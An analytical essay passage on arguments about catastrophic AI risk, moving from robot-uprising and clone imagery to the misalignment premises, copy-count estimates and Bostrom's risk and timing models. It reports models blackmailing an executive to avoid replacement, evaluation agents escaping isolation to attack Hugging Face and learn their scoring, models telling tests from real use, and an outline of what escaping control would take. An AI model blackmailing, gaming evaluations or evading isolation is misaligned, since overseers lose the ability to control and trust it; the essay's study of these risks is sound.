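Writers sometimes use the phrase "robot uprising" without meaning it as an insult. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* introduced warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whereas Reason's *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* is more sceptical of people who see signs of catastrophe in new technology.

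Yudkowsky has called the idea of robot rebellion "silly". He thinks people resent exploitation and want to overthrow the chief because their ancestors evolved in tribes, and machines have no such ancestry. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, quotes these remarks and concludes that he expects advanced machines to be too far above us to bother wiping us out. That seems to be a misreading. The sentence it quotes begins "Even if an AI tries to exterminate humanity", and goes on to dismiss the idea that the AI would make speeches to justify itself. Yudkowsky rejects the motives that films give machines, but he still thinks machines could kill us.

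Some transhumanists have invited the caricature. Anissimov's warning about minds that would make Hitler and Stalin look like amateurs suggests a machine with a tyrant's personality. The survey *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* counts "robotic armies" among the familiar images that guide how people imagine the distant future.

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks contains neither a robot uprising nor a clone army. The closest entry to an uprising is a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. The only robots on the list are the size of bacteria, and in the main scenario they destroy the biosphere because a malicious person releases them. Bostrom mentions "robot warriors" only once, as an example of how films mislead us. Films often show heroes repelling an invasion, but they rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with nothing to replace it, because nobody would enjoy watching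 that. He called this "good-story bias" and suggested that we should take dramatic scenarios less seriously and dull ones more seriously.

A critic can turn this advice against Bostrom. A machine that outwits its makers also makes a good story, much better than a disaster caused by poor maintenance. If we follow his advice, we should be a little suspicious of how easily we can imagine a hostile superintelligence.

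The prospect of human cloning caused alarm after February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult. Within weeks, people warned that some would clone themselves for spare parts, that thieves would steal DNA and clone its owners without their consent, and that others would dig up the dead and bring them back. *Human cloning pushes the ethical envelope* (1997) reported these fears and called the examples "fraught with scientific and legal impossibilities".

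Official committees had more ordinary worries. America's National Bioethics Advisory Commission in 1997 and its National Academy of Sciences in 2002 both concluded that trying to clone a person would be unethical at that time, mainly because the attempt would probably injure someone. Other opponents thought cloning would be wrong even if it were safe. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who first wrote about its moral dangers in 1967, supported a ban when he testified to Congress (Kass 2001, *The Ethics of Cloning*). He later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which wrote *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002).

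The New Atlantis, which had mocked transhumanists' caution, took the same side. In 2015 it published *The Threat of Human Cloning*, which described cloning as morally repugnant and called for a permanent ban in the United States. So critics of transhumanism have also issued grave warnings about technologies that barely existed, and nobody should dismiss their moral objections with talk of clone armies.

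Carrico once used the phrase "clone armies" in a 2013 post on Amor Mundi, where he listed them with designer babies among things that did not exist and would not exist soon. He was answering an article about transhumanism on the anti-abortion website LifeNews, not a futurist's warning. He complained that people who celebrate imaginary technologies and people who dread them both neglect real problems, such as the lack of clean water and basic healthcare.

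### The argument without the robots

The usual argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic has four premises:

1. An AI system can be very capable without having good aims.
2. For many different aims, it is useful to have more resources and to keep running.
3. Training may give a system aims that its makers did not intend.
4. A capable system with such aims may resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off.

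If all four are true of a sufficiently powerful system, people could permanently lose control of it, and might die as a side effect of something it does for another purpose.

The premises do not include hatred. Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, compared the danger with what happens to ant colonies when we put up a building, which we do without hating ants. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* quotes him as saying that a superintelligence might tear the Earth apart to make solar panels without taking our interests into account.

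The argument doesn't require an AI to be conscious either. A chess program protects its king although, as far as anyone knows, it feels nothing. An AI also doesn't need a robot body if it can use computers and get people to act for it. The Future of Life Institute, in a passage quoted by the magazine Paper, warned that a wealthy superintelligence "could easily pay or manipulate many humans to unwittingly do its bidding".

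Carrico rejects even this version. In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, he asks why we should keep the folklore about indifferent machines once we have given up the folklore about malevolent ones. If the driver of a giant bulldozer collapses and the bulldozer swerves into a crowded street, people are in real danger, but saying that the bulldozer has a mind doesn't help. He thinks such talk also lets the guilty escape, because people who discuss "killer robots" as if they acted alone forget those who designed, paid for and deployed them.

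A heat-seeking missile is a better comparison than a bulldozer, because it turns when the aircraft it is following turns, whereas a driverless bulldozer carries on in whatever direction it is pointing. The pilot can predict the missile's path from what it is following. The word "aim" in the four premises need only mean that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards some result even when circumstances change. We can say this without crediting the system with a mind. Carrico is right about responsibility, though, since whoever fires the missile is to blame for what it hits.

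### Objections to the premises

Bostrom calls a stronger form of the first premise the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and do it. That would require moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being could find. Knowing those truths would also have to be enough to make it act on them, yet many intelligent people have done things they knew were wrong.

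A better objection is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. A skilled doctor could want to poison people, but medical schools don't pick their students at random, and very few doctors are poisoners. AI companies don't pick their systems' aims at random either. They start with an enormous amount of human writing and then train the system to be helpful. So the first premise means we can't rely on intelligence alone to make AI good, but it doesn't show that bad aims are likely.

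The second premise is instrumental convergence, which most of the experts in the small 2025 survey had never heard of. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't if somebody has switched it off. Money and computing power are useful for an even wider range of purposes.

But something can be useful and still not be worth pursuing. A system with an hour to book a flight gains nothing from a plan to get rich by next year. Avoiding shutdown has drawbacks too. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but a 5% chance of being switched off first, so its overall chance is 85.5%. If it could disable the switch without any risk, its chance would rise to 90%. But if people would shut it down whenever they caught it doing this, disabling the switch would help only if the chance of being caught were below 5%.

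Under good supervision, even a completely single-minded system would do better to leave its off switch alone. The premise becomes worrying when a system could probably resist successfully, or when its aim is so ambitious that many people would want to stop it.

The way engineers train modern AI systems matters for the third premise. They adjust a system's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores well on training tasks. They don't write its aims into it line by line, and different aims can earn the same score. If a system is rewarded whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good software or to make the tests pass by any available means. People may not notice the difference until the system finds a way to cheat.

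Older examples are usually about machines that follow instructions too literally. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", a term John Danaher explains in an essay for the IEET. Programmers give a superintelligence a goal that seems harmless, and it achieves the goal in a way they would hate. Told to make people happy, for instance, it might keep everyone on a steady dose of heroin.

The critics at The New Atlantis gave a more everyday example. A robot is looking after a busy couple's young children, and one of them asks for ice cream. Sugar and fat are bad for the child, but too little fat is bad too, and perhaps the child is sad and nothing else will help. If the child takes the ice cream without permission, how much force may the robot use? They concluded that we would have to solve all of ethics before we could guarantee that robots behave ethically.

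That standard is too high, because human babysitters manage well without having solved ethics. The examples are also out of date. A present-day chatbot can explain why a person who asks for happiness doesn't want heroin, and it would probably handle the ice cream as sensibly as most babysitters. The remaining worry is that a system may understand what we want and still do something else, just as a dishonest accountant understands the tax rules and breaks them.

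The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case against this premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their main reason is that organisations give a new technology important work only after it has done well at less important work. An organisation would withdraw and redesign a robot that stole paper clips when told to fetch them quickly, long before putting it in charge of a factory.

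This is a good reply to fears about machines that lack common sense. It is less convincing if a system can tell when people are testing it, because it could then behave well until it had something important to do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as a serious but solvable engineering problem. They may be right, but that depends on whether small failures come before large ones and whether companies under pressure from competitors stop to fix them.

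Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the fourth premise by arguing that people can control a system without being sure of its aims. A bank doesn't need to prove that every cashier is honest, because it limits what each one can do, keeps records and requires a second signature for large sums. Companies could similarly restrict an AI system's permissions, monitor what it does, use other AI systems to check it, and build in ways to halt it. A system with harmful aims would still have to defeat all these precautions to act on them.

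But precautions cost money. Companies buy AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, largely to avoid paying people to supervise every step. Paying someone to approve actions costs little when a cashier needs approval twice a day, but a lot when an agent takes ten thousand actions an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laws and liability can make safety profitable, as they have for aircraft. So this part of the disagreement is as much about how companies and governments will behave as about machines.

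People could also lose control without any resistance from the machines. Gizmodo quotes a passage in which people let computers make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is so complex that turning the computers off "would amount to suicide". The magazine credits the passage to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, but Joy was quoting the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he had found in one of Kurzweil's books. The origin of the idea is a poor guide to its merits, as with the Nazi research on smoking.

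A system might also be dangerous because it isn't capable enough. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, feared that armies would let robotic weapons decide when to attack and that the weapons' mistakes would escalate a conflict, which could happen even if all four premises were false.

### Copies

An army of human clones would take about eighteen years to raise, because each clone would start as a baby and have to learn everything from the beginning. A copied AI system has none of these limitations, because it starts with everything the original has learned. The fear behind the clone army therefore makes more sense for software than for people.

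Stuart Armstrong imagined someone copying a human-level AI a hundred times, training each copy in a different profession, and then copying each of those a hundred times. This would produce ten thousand skilled workers, perhaps within a week. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom thought that unless somebody limited their reproduction, uploaded people might copy themselves so freely that they would soon be as short of resources as Thomas Malthus had expected the poor to be.

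In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom described how copying could end badly without any violence. Uploads and AI systems could multiply almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Those that only worked and multiplied would outcompete those that spent resources on play, art or anything else unprofitable. If nobody reliably enforced property rights, the losers would eventually die out, and perhaps nothing we value would survive. A tax on the pure workers could prevent this, but only if no society undercut the others by refusing to charge it. Bostrom called the argument a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof.

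We can estimate how many copies a developer could run. When a language model reads or writes a token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

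If the developer spends the same number of operations on running the model, it can generate 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens. The model's size cancels out because a larger model takes more computation to run, but its developer also has more computing power.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The computing power used for that training could generate about 45 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as a person speaks, produces roughly 315 million in a year, so the same computing power could keep about 143,000 copies running for a year.

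The estimate is rough, and each of the following changes to its assumptions makes a large difference.

| Change to the assumptions | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| None | 143,000 |
| The developer trains the model on 30 trillion tokens | 285,000 |
| The chips work a quarter as efficiently when they generate text | 36,000 |
| Each copy writes 100 tokens a second | 14,300 |
| Each copy reads nine tokens for every one it writes, at the same cost | 14,300 |

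The formula also leaves out the extra computation needed to process very long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should be the number in use. On the other hand, the estimate allows only as many operations as the training run used. If that run lasted three months, the same chips could do four times as much work in a year.

These copies wouldn't necessarily form an army. Two copies of the same chess program will compete against each other if they are set up to, and thousands of copies working for different customers may have no contact with one another. The copies would also depend on somebody's data centre and electricity.

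Running many copies of a model makes rare faults common. If a model does something dangerous once in every million hours of work, a single copy running non-stop would do it about once every 114 years on average, but 143,000 copies would do it about every seven hours. Since the copies are identical, though, a developer that finds the fault can correct it in all of them at once, much faster than a general could retrain an army of clones.

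### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called "agentic misalignment". Its researchers gave sixteen leading models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model read messages revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every company sometimes did something harmful, and several models blackmailed the executive in most trials. The models did such things less often when told not to, but didn't stop.

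Sceptics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had left the compromising messages where the models were bound to find them, and had removed most of the harmless ways for them to achieve their goals. The models may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

The objection is right that we can't estimate how often models would resort to blackmail from a situation designed to produce it. But we can still learn what a system is able to do from contrived tests, as engineers do from crash tests. The results support a modest form of the fourth premise, that some models will act against the people in charge of them when their instructions conflict with being replaced, though blackmailing one fictional executive is far short of taking control of anything.

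The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss, because the victim was real and nobody had planned the attack as a test of misalignment. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

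This fits the second and third premises quite well. The agents sought information and access because these would help them do well, and they pursued a good score in a way their makers had not intended. None of this required hatred of Hugging Face. The agents also cooperated in large numbers, although about 500 of those on the message board did not join in, so even a large group of similar agents doesn't always act together.

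A sceptic can argue that the evaluation tested hacking, so the agents were doing their assigned work and merely attacked the wrong target. That makes the episode less surprising, but the agents had been isolated specifically to limit what they could attack. They don't appear to have sought power for its own sake or to have had any plan beyond the evaluation, and people could investigate them afterwards.

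Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably claim some support from the incident. A serious failure was discovered before anyone had put such agents in charge of something vital, and OpenAI paused its training in response. But their argument also depends on precautions that work, and here a leading company believed its agents were isolated when they were not.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts contributed to, reviews other people's research and adds no new experiments. It came out in February, some months before the break-in. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control but were improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without help. Experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

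One of its findings bears directly on the argument that bad systems will fail early tests. It had become more common for models to tell a test from real use. A model that can do this doesn't necessarily behave worse when nobody is testing it, but its good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

To escape human control for long, an AI system would have to follow a successful break-in by copying itself to computers its owners couldn't reach, paying for electricity and repairs or getting someone else to pay, and avoiding the people and other AI systems looking for it. Researchers can test these abilities one at a time, long before any system has them all. If a system could keep itself running for months on rented computers while experts tried to find it, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary precautions would be much harder to share.

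## Whether the case for caution depends on a utopian future

An AI system that escaped its owners could kill people who have never heard of mind uploading. But the misalignment argument doesn't establish how bad human extinction would be, or how much we should give up to avoid it. Many researchers on existential risk have answered those questions by pointing to the vast and happy posthuman future that extinction would prevent. Critics can therefore make a philosophical version of their charge that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They say the hope for a posthuman future is part of the warning itself, because an existential risk is by definition a threat to humanity's potential, and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the definition, thought that potential was posthuman.

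### What the definitions count as a catastrophe

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he revised this to a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will suffer a lasting and severe loss of its "potential for desirable future development".

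Hardly anyone objects to counting extinction. The dispute is about "potential", which Bostrom explained in each paper by sorting existential risks into four classes.

| Class in 2002 | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Bang: intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Crunch: human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
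| Shriek: some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a sliver of what was possible and desirable | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that wastes most of its value for good |
| Whimper: a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Subsequent ruination: a mature civilisation starts well and later ruins its prospects |

Three of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk in 2002 mention posthumanity. By 2013 he had replaced the term with "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. The new term is more neutral, since a civilisation could be able to upload minds and choose not to. But his examples of what a mature civilisation could do include redesigning human biology and creating emulated minds. He also wrote that permanently ruling out such changes to human nature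 "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

Under either definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived on Earth for the next billion years in peace, freedom and good health, with technology much like ours. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave a similar example in *Democratising Risk* (2021), when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They pointed out that the framework puts a fair and sustainable society without major technological progress in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

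The critics are right that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe contains a transhumanist judgement. He could reply that one category can include outcomes that differ greatly in how bad they are, and he did write that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. But in the same paper he called the other three classes of existential catastrophe "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

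That judgement has only a limited effect on the warnings. In 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch was much less probable than a bang, so most of the danger he described would remain if we removed stagnation from the list. Several of his other scenarios, such as a permanent and repressive world government, would horrify even people who have no interest in becoming posthuman.

### Ten million years of delay

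In "Astronomical Waste", a short paper published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003, Bostrom estimated what we lose while we wait for a posthuman future. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of each star to run about 10⁴² computer operations a second.
3. A simulated human mind needs about 10¹⁷ operations a second.
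4. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at once.
5. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of a thousand years would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or ten million years, and Bostrom wrote that such a cut would justify an even longer delay.

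In this argument, a utopian hope supports extreme caution. The argument requires that simulated people would be conscious, that our descendants could spread through space, and that creating a happy person is as good as giving the same amount of happy life to someone who already exists. Many people deny the last of these.

The conclusion changes little without the simulations and the space travel. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also made an estimate that counted only biological people who never leave Earth. If a billion people can live here at a time for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. A person who finds uploading repulsive could accept this calculation. The enormous numbers come mostly from counting possible future people as much as present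 ones, which is a longtermist premise more than a transhumanist one.

Many people will think the premise has unacceptable implications. If that minute cut in risk is worth 100 million lives, a government should apparently let 50 million of its citizens die to achieve it. Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion. He recommends maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he adds that morality has other ends. That is sensible, but he doesn't explain how much weight those ends should have against benefits this large.

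### TESCREAL and the end of our species

Gebru and Torres think that dreams like Bostrom's have driven the race to build AGI. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, they argue roughly as follows:

1. The seven movements share people, funders and hopes, above all the hope that enhanced or digital descendants will spread through space.
2. These hopes descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.
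3. People with these hopes expect AGI either to deliver utopia or to destroy any chance of it, so they try to build a safe AGI before someone else builds a dangerous one.
4. The resulting race exploits workers, concentrates power and hurts people who are already badly off, while the builders say they are working for all humanity.
5. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined purpose instead.

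Some historical evidence supports the third step. The founders of DeepMind met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit in 2010, and some of OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to leaving AGI to Google. The second step is much less informative, because a disreputable origin doesn't by itself discredit an idea. A critic has to show that something objectionable in eugenics survives in the modern movement.

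Torres tries to show this in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The argument depends on distinguishing "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent only final extinction, and that they count posthumans as part of "humanity" without telling their readers.

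The evidence comes mostly from Yudkowsky's conversations. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wouldn't mind being replaced by a better organism, but worried that "the organism won't be better". He told someone else that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, though he added that we don't face that choice. He has also imagined clearing everyone off the Earth and leaving it as a park. Torres concludes that our species loses either way, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill us and a controllable one would bring about a utopia in which posthumans replace us.

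The quotations are good evidence that Yudkowsky's values differ somewhat from those of most of his readers, but weaker evidence that a controllable superintelligence would end our species. In a passage that Torres also quotes, Yudkowsky sees a case for letting people choose eternal youth without any upgrades to their brains. Even if everyone had that option, our species might dwindle because parents preferred posthuman children, but that would be very different from a massacre. Still, Yudkowsky doubts whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman ones were possible. He compares the ordinary child to one whose parents chose to have it disabled, and Torres has reason to hear an echo of eugenics in that.

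Torres also accuses the two men of hiding their aims, which is close to the charge that warnings make transhumanism respectable. Their institute did say in a 2024 report that never building machines smarter than humans "would be tragic". But someone who read only the book could easily think they wanted nobody ever to build such machines.

Torres agrees with them about the danger. In the Truthdig article, Torres states that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, although Torres doesn't think anybody is close to building one. Torres also doubts that people could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, and so wants a permanent ban. Torres's position, like Hinton's and Bengio's, is evidence that the fear doesn't depend on a longing for utopia. Torres and Yudkowsky could sign the same treaty today, but they would disagree once somebody claimed to have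 solved the alignment problem.

### Whether everyone needs the same kind of survival

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction without first having to agree on a utopia. They call the field's dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much well-being as possible. Few people hold all three views, and 90% of the 760 people who answered a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association were men. Cremer and Kemp worry that a small and powerful group could choose which risks everyone else has to run, though they don't claim that the views' narrow following makes them false.

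They propose dividing the field into four subjects: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different kinds of society, the causes of global catastrophes and the causes of extinction. Scientists could then study the causes without deciding what humanity's potential is. The division would also prevent the common mistake of equating existential catastrophe with extinction. For example, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, and journalists often report this as the chance of extinction, although it also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent dystopias.

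A drawback of the proposal is that a scientist who studied only extinction would miss an AI takeover that left people alive but powerless. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral views would condemn. Permanent subjection to a machine is surely one of them, and we can condemn it without agreeing about uploading or space travel.

Cremer and Kemp also noted that researchers who supported stopping some dangerous experiments in biology seldom proposed stopping AI, even though Ord ranked AI as the greater danger. One possible explanation, they wrote, was that "this is about desire, not tractability", since the utopia requires advanced AI but not more dangerous viruses. This suspicion was reasonable in 2021, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who are campaigning to stop AI even though they want it more than almost anyone.

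Adam Becker rejects the field much more completely. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that technology executives and the thinkers they support believe in a kind of technological salvation, which reduces social problems to technical ones and gives companies a moral excuse for endless growth. He considers superintelligence a fantasy and thinks that people will not settle other worlds. Even if an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs were heading for Earth, he writes, you would be better off here than in the kind of Martian base Musk wants to build, because the colonists would certainly die without supplies from Earth.

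Milan Ćirković (2026) has answered him in an extremely hostile review, *The penalty of Adams*. Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer who edited the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom, argues that no future, whatever one's politics, is possible without "successful management of X-risks". Humanity has to survive for a socialist to get high taxes or a billionaire to get a city on Mars.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the study of extinction as a billionaires' project. But it doesn't justify Bostrom's wider definition. The peaceful society that stays on Earth for a billion years needs to avoid asteroids and plagues, but it doesn't need to reach technological maturity. The need to survive also doesn't show which dangers are real. Ćirković himself calls the belief that advanced AI would exterminate us "unsupported nonsense". He thinks AI systems would be our descendants,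 and quotes the economist Robin Hanson's argument that natural selection doesn't favour fighting one's descendants. But natural selection is a poor guide to whom we should fear, and an AI system carries none of our genes.

Ćirković also denies that posthumans would have to replace us, because new forms of life often leave the old ones in place. Bacteria still thrive some two billion years after more complex cells evolved. He is right that replacement isn't inevitable, but it can happen, as it did to the Neanderthals.

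Some of his other complaints are unfair. He says Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligence impossible while wanting governments to restrain the companies that pursue it. But the two positions are consistent, because companies may do damage while pursuing something they can't achieve. A government could stop a company from spending people's pensions on a perpetual-motion machine for the same reason.

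### Counting only people who are alive now

The simplest reply to the critics is that the risk of catastrophe matters even if we count only people alive today, and leave out posthumans, digital minds and future generations. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that some disaster will kill everyone. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million. Most probably nobody would die, but ignoring the risk for that reason would be as odd as driving without a seat belt because most journeys end safely.

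Carl Shulman, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley developed this kind of reply in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023). They think the usual longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which a democratic government can't ask of its citizens. They recommend instead the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for road safety and air pollution.

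This method puts a price on small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $120 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use similar figures. Shulman and Thornley proposed measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expected to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. With a US population of about 330 million, the measures would save 330,000 American lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. That is a tenth of what the government is normally willing to pay, even when counting only American lives.

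The weak point is the estimated 0.1-point cut in risk, because nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened. The programme would still break even if the estimate were ten times too high and the true cut were only 0.01 points. If the estimate were a hundred times too high, each life saved would cost about $120 million, and the government should spend the money on something else.

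A critic could also object, correctly, that this reply defends a smaller conclusion than longtermists wanted. Under cost-benefit analysis, a government would stop once the cheap measures are in place, whereas "Astronomical Waste" implies that it should continue almost regardless of cost. The case for spending much more than governments do today doesn't depend on a utopia, or even on counting future people, though a case for sacrificing nearly everything else would have to count at least future people.

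There are also reasons to care about extinction besides expected deaths. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project that includes justice, science, the arts and our grandchildren's lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of what people would suffer as it happened, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Someone could accept either view without wanting to live past ninety.

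### When the promise argues for speed

The calculation for people now alive changes completely if one of the transhumanist promises is true. About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths as soon as someone switched it on, each day of delay would allow nearly 170,000 preventable deaths, and a delay could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected deaths avoided | Time in which as many people now die |
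|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million | 48 days |
| 1 percentage point | 82 million | 16 months |
| 10 percentage points | 820 million | 13 years |

In "Astronomical Waste", cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth ten million years of delay, but here it is worth sixteen months. If superintelligence wouldn't lengthen anyone's life, none of these lives would be lost to the delay, and waiting would be much easier to justify.

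Bostrom noticed the problem in 2002, when he wrote that many of us want very much not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. If we give special weight to people now alive, he added, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would count as a major existential risk, because almost all of us would be dead by then. He left open whether we should give them that weight, but more than twenty years later he has worked out what follows if we do.

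Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model makes four assumptions:

- Only people who already exist count.
- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live.
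- If superintelligence goes well, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

If x is the chance that the launch goes badly, launching now gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97%. Under this model, launching is therefore better than never launching, even if the machine is very likely to kill everyone.

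Bostrom next adds the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the danger. During the delay, about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. According to his formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is 19%.

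The table below shows how these results change as the promise gets smaller. The last three columns assume that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The paper gives the second column's figures for 1,400 and 60 years, and the delays for 1,400 years. The other figures follow from its formulas.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Stop waiting when the risk reaches | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if the risk starts at 50% |
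|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 years | 33% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 40 years (no gain) | 0% | 0% | Never launch | Never launch |

Most of the hurry comes from the hope of a very long life, which can justify launching even when it is unlikely to be fulfilled. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of giving us 1,400 years and otherwise left our lives as they are, the average would be 176 years, and launching now would beat never launching at any risk below 77%. With a 1% chance, the limit would still be 25%. The reasoning resembles that of "Astronomical Waste", where a small chance of something enormous outweighs nearly everything else.

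Bostrom adds several complications to the model, some of which favour patience. If people care 3% less about each later year, the distant centuries lose most of their value. With a 50% risk that research can't reduce, the best choice in the model then changes from launching at once to never launching. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

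In a more realistic version, Bostrom supposes that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study a finished AGI, so he suggests moving quickly until AGI exists and then often pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that an earlier or clumsier pause could drive the work underground or turn into a permanent ban, though he also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He writes that it "becomes clear" that superintelligence would raise our life expectancy if it came reasonably soon. A copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum has "plausible" instead of "clear". The weaker word is right, because Bostrom assumes the rejuvenation treatments without showing that a superintelligence could produce them, or how long it would take to test them and treat eight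 billion people.

Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that the race towards superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65. Bostrom reckons that people who are older, ill or poor have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. Häggström's reaction shows that people don't judge such gambles only by their own life expectancy.

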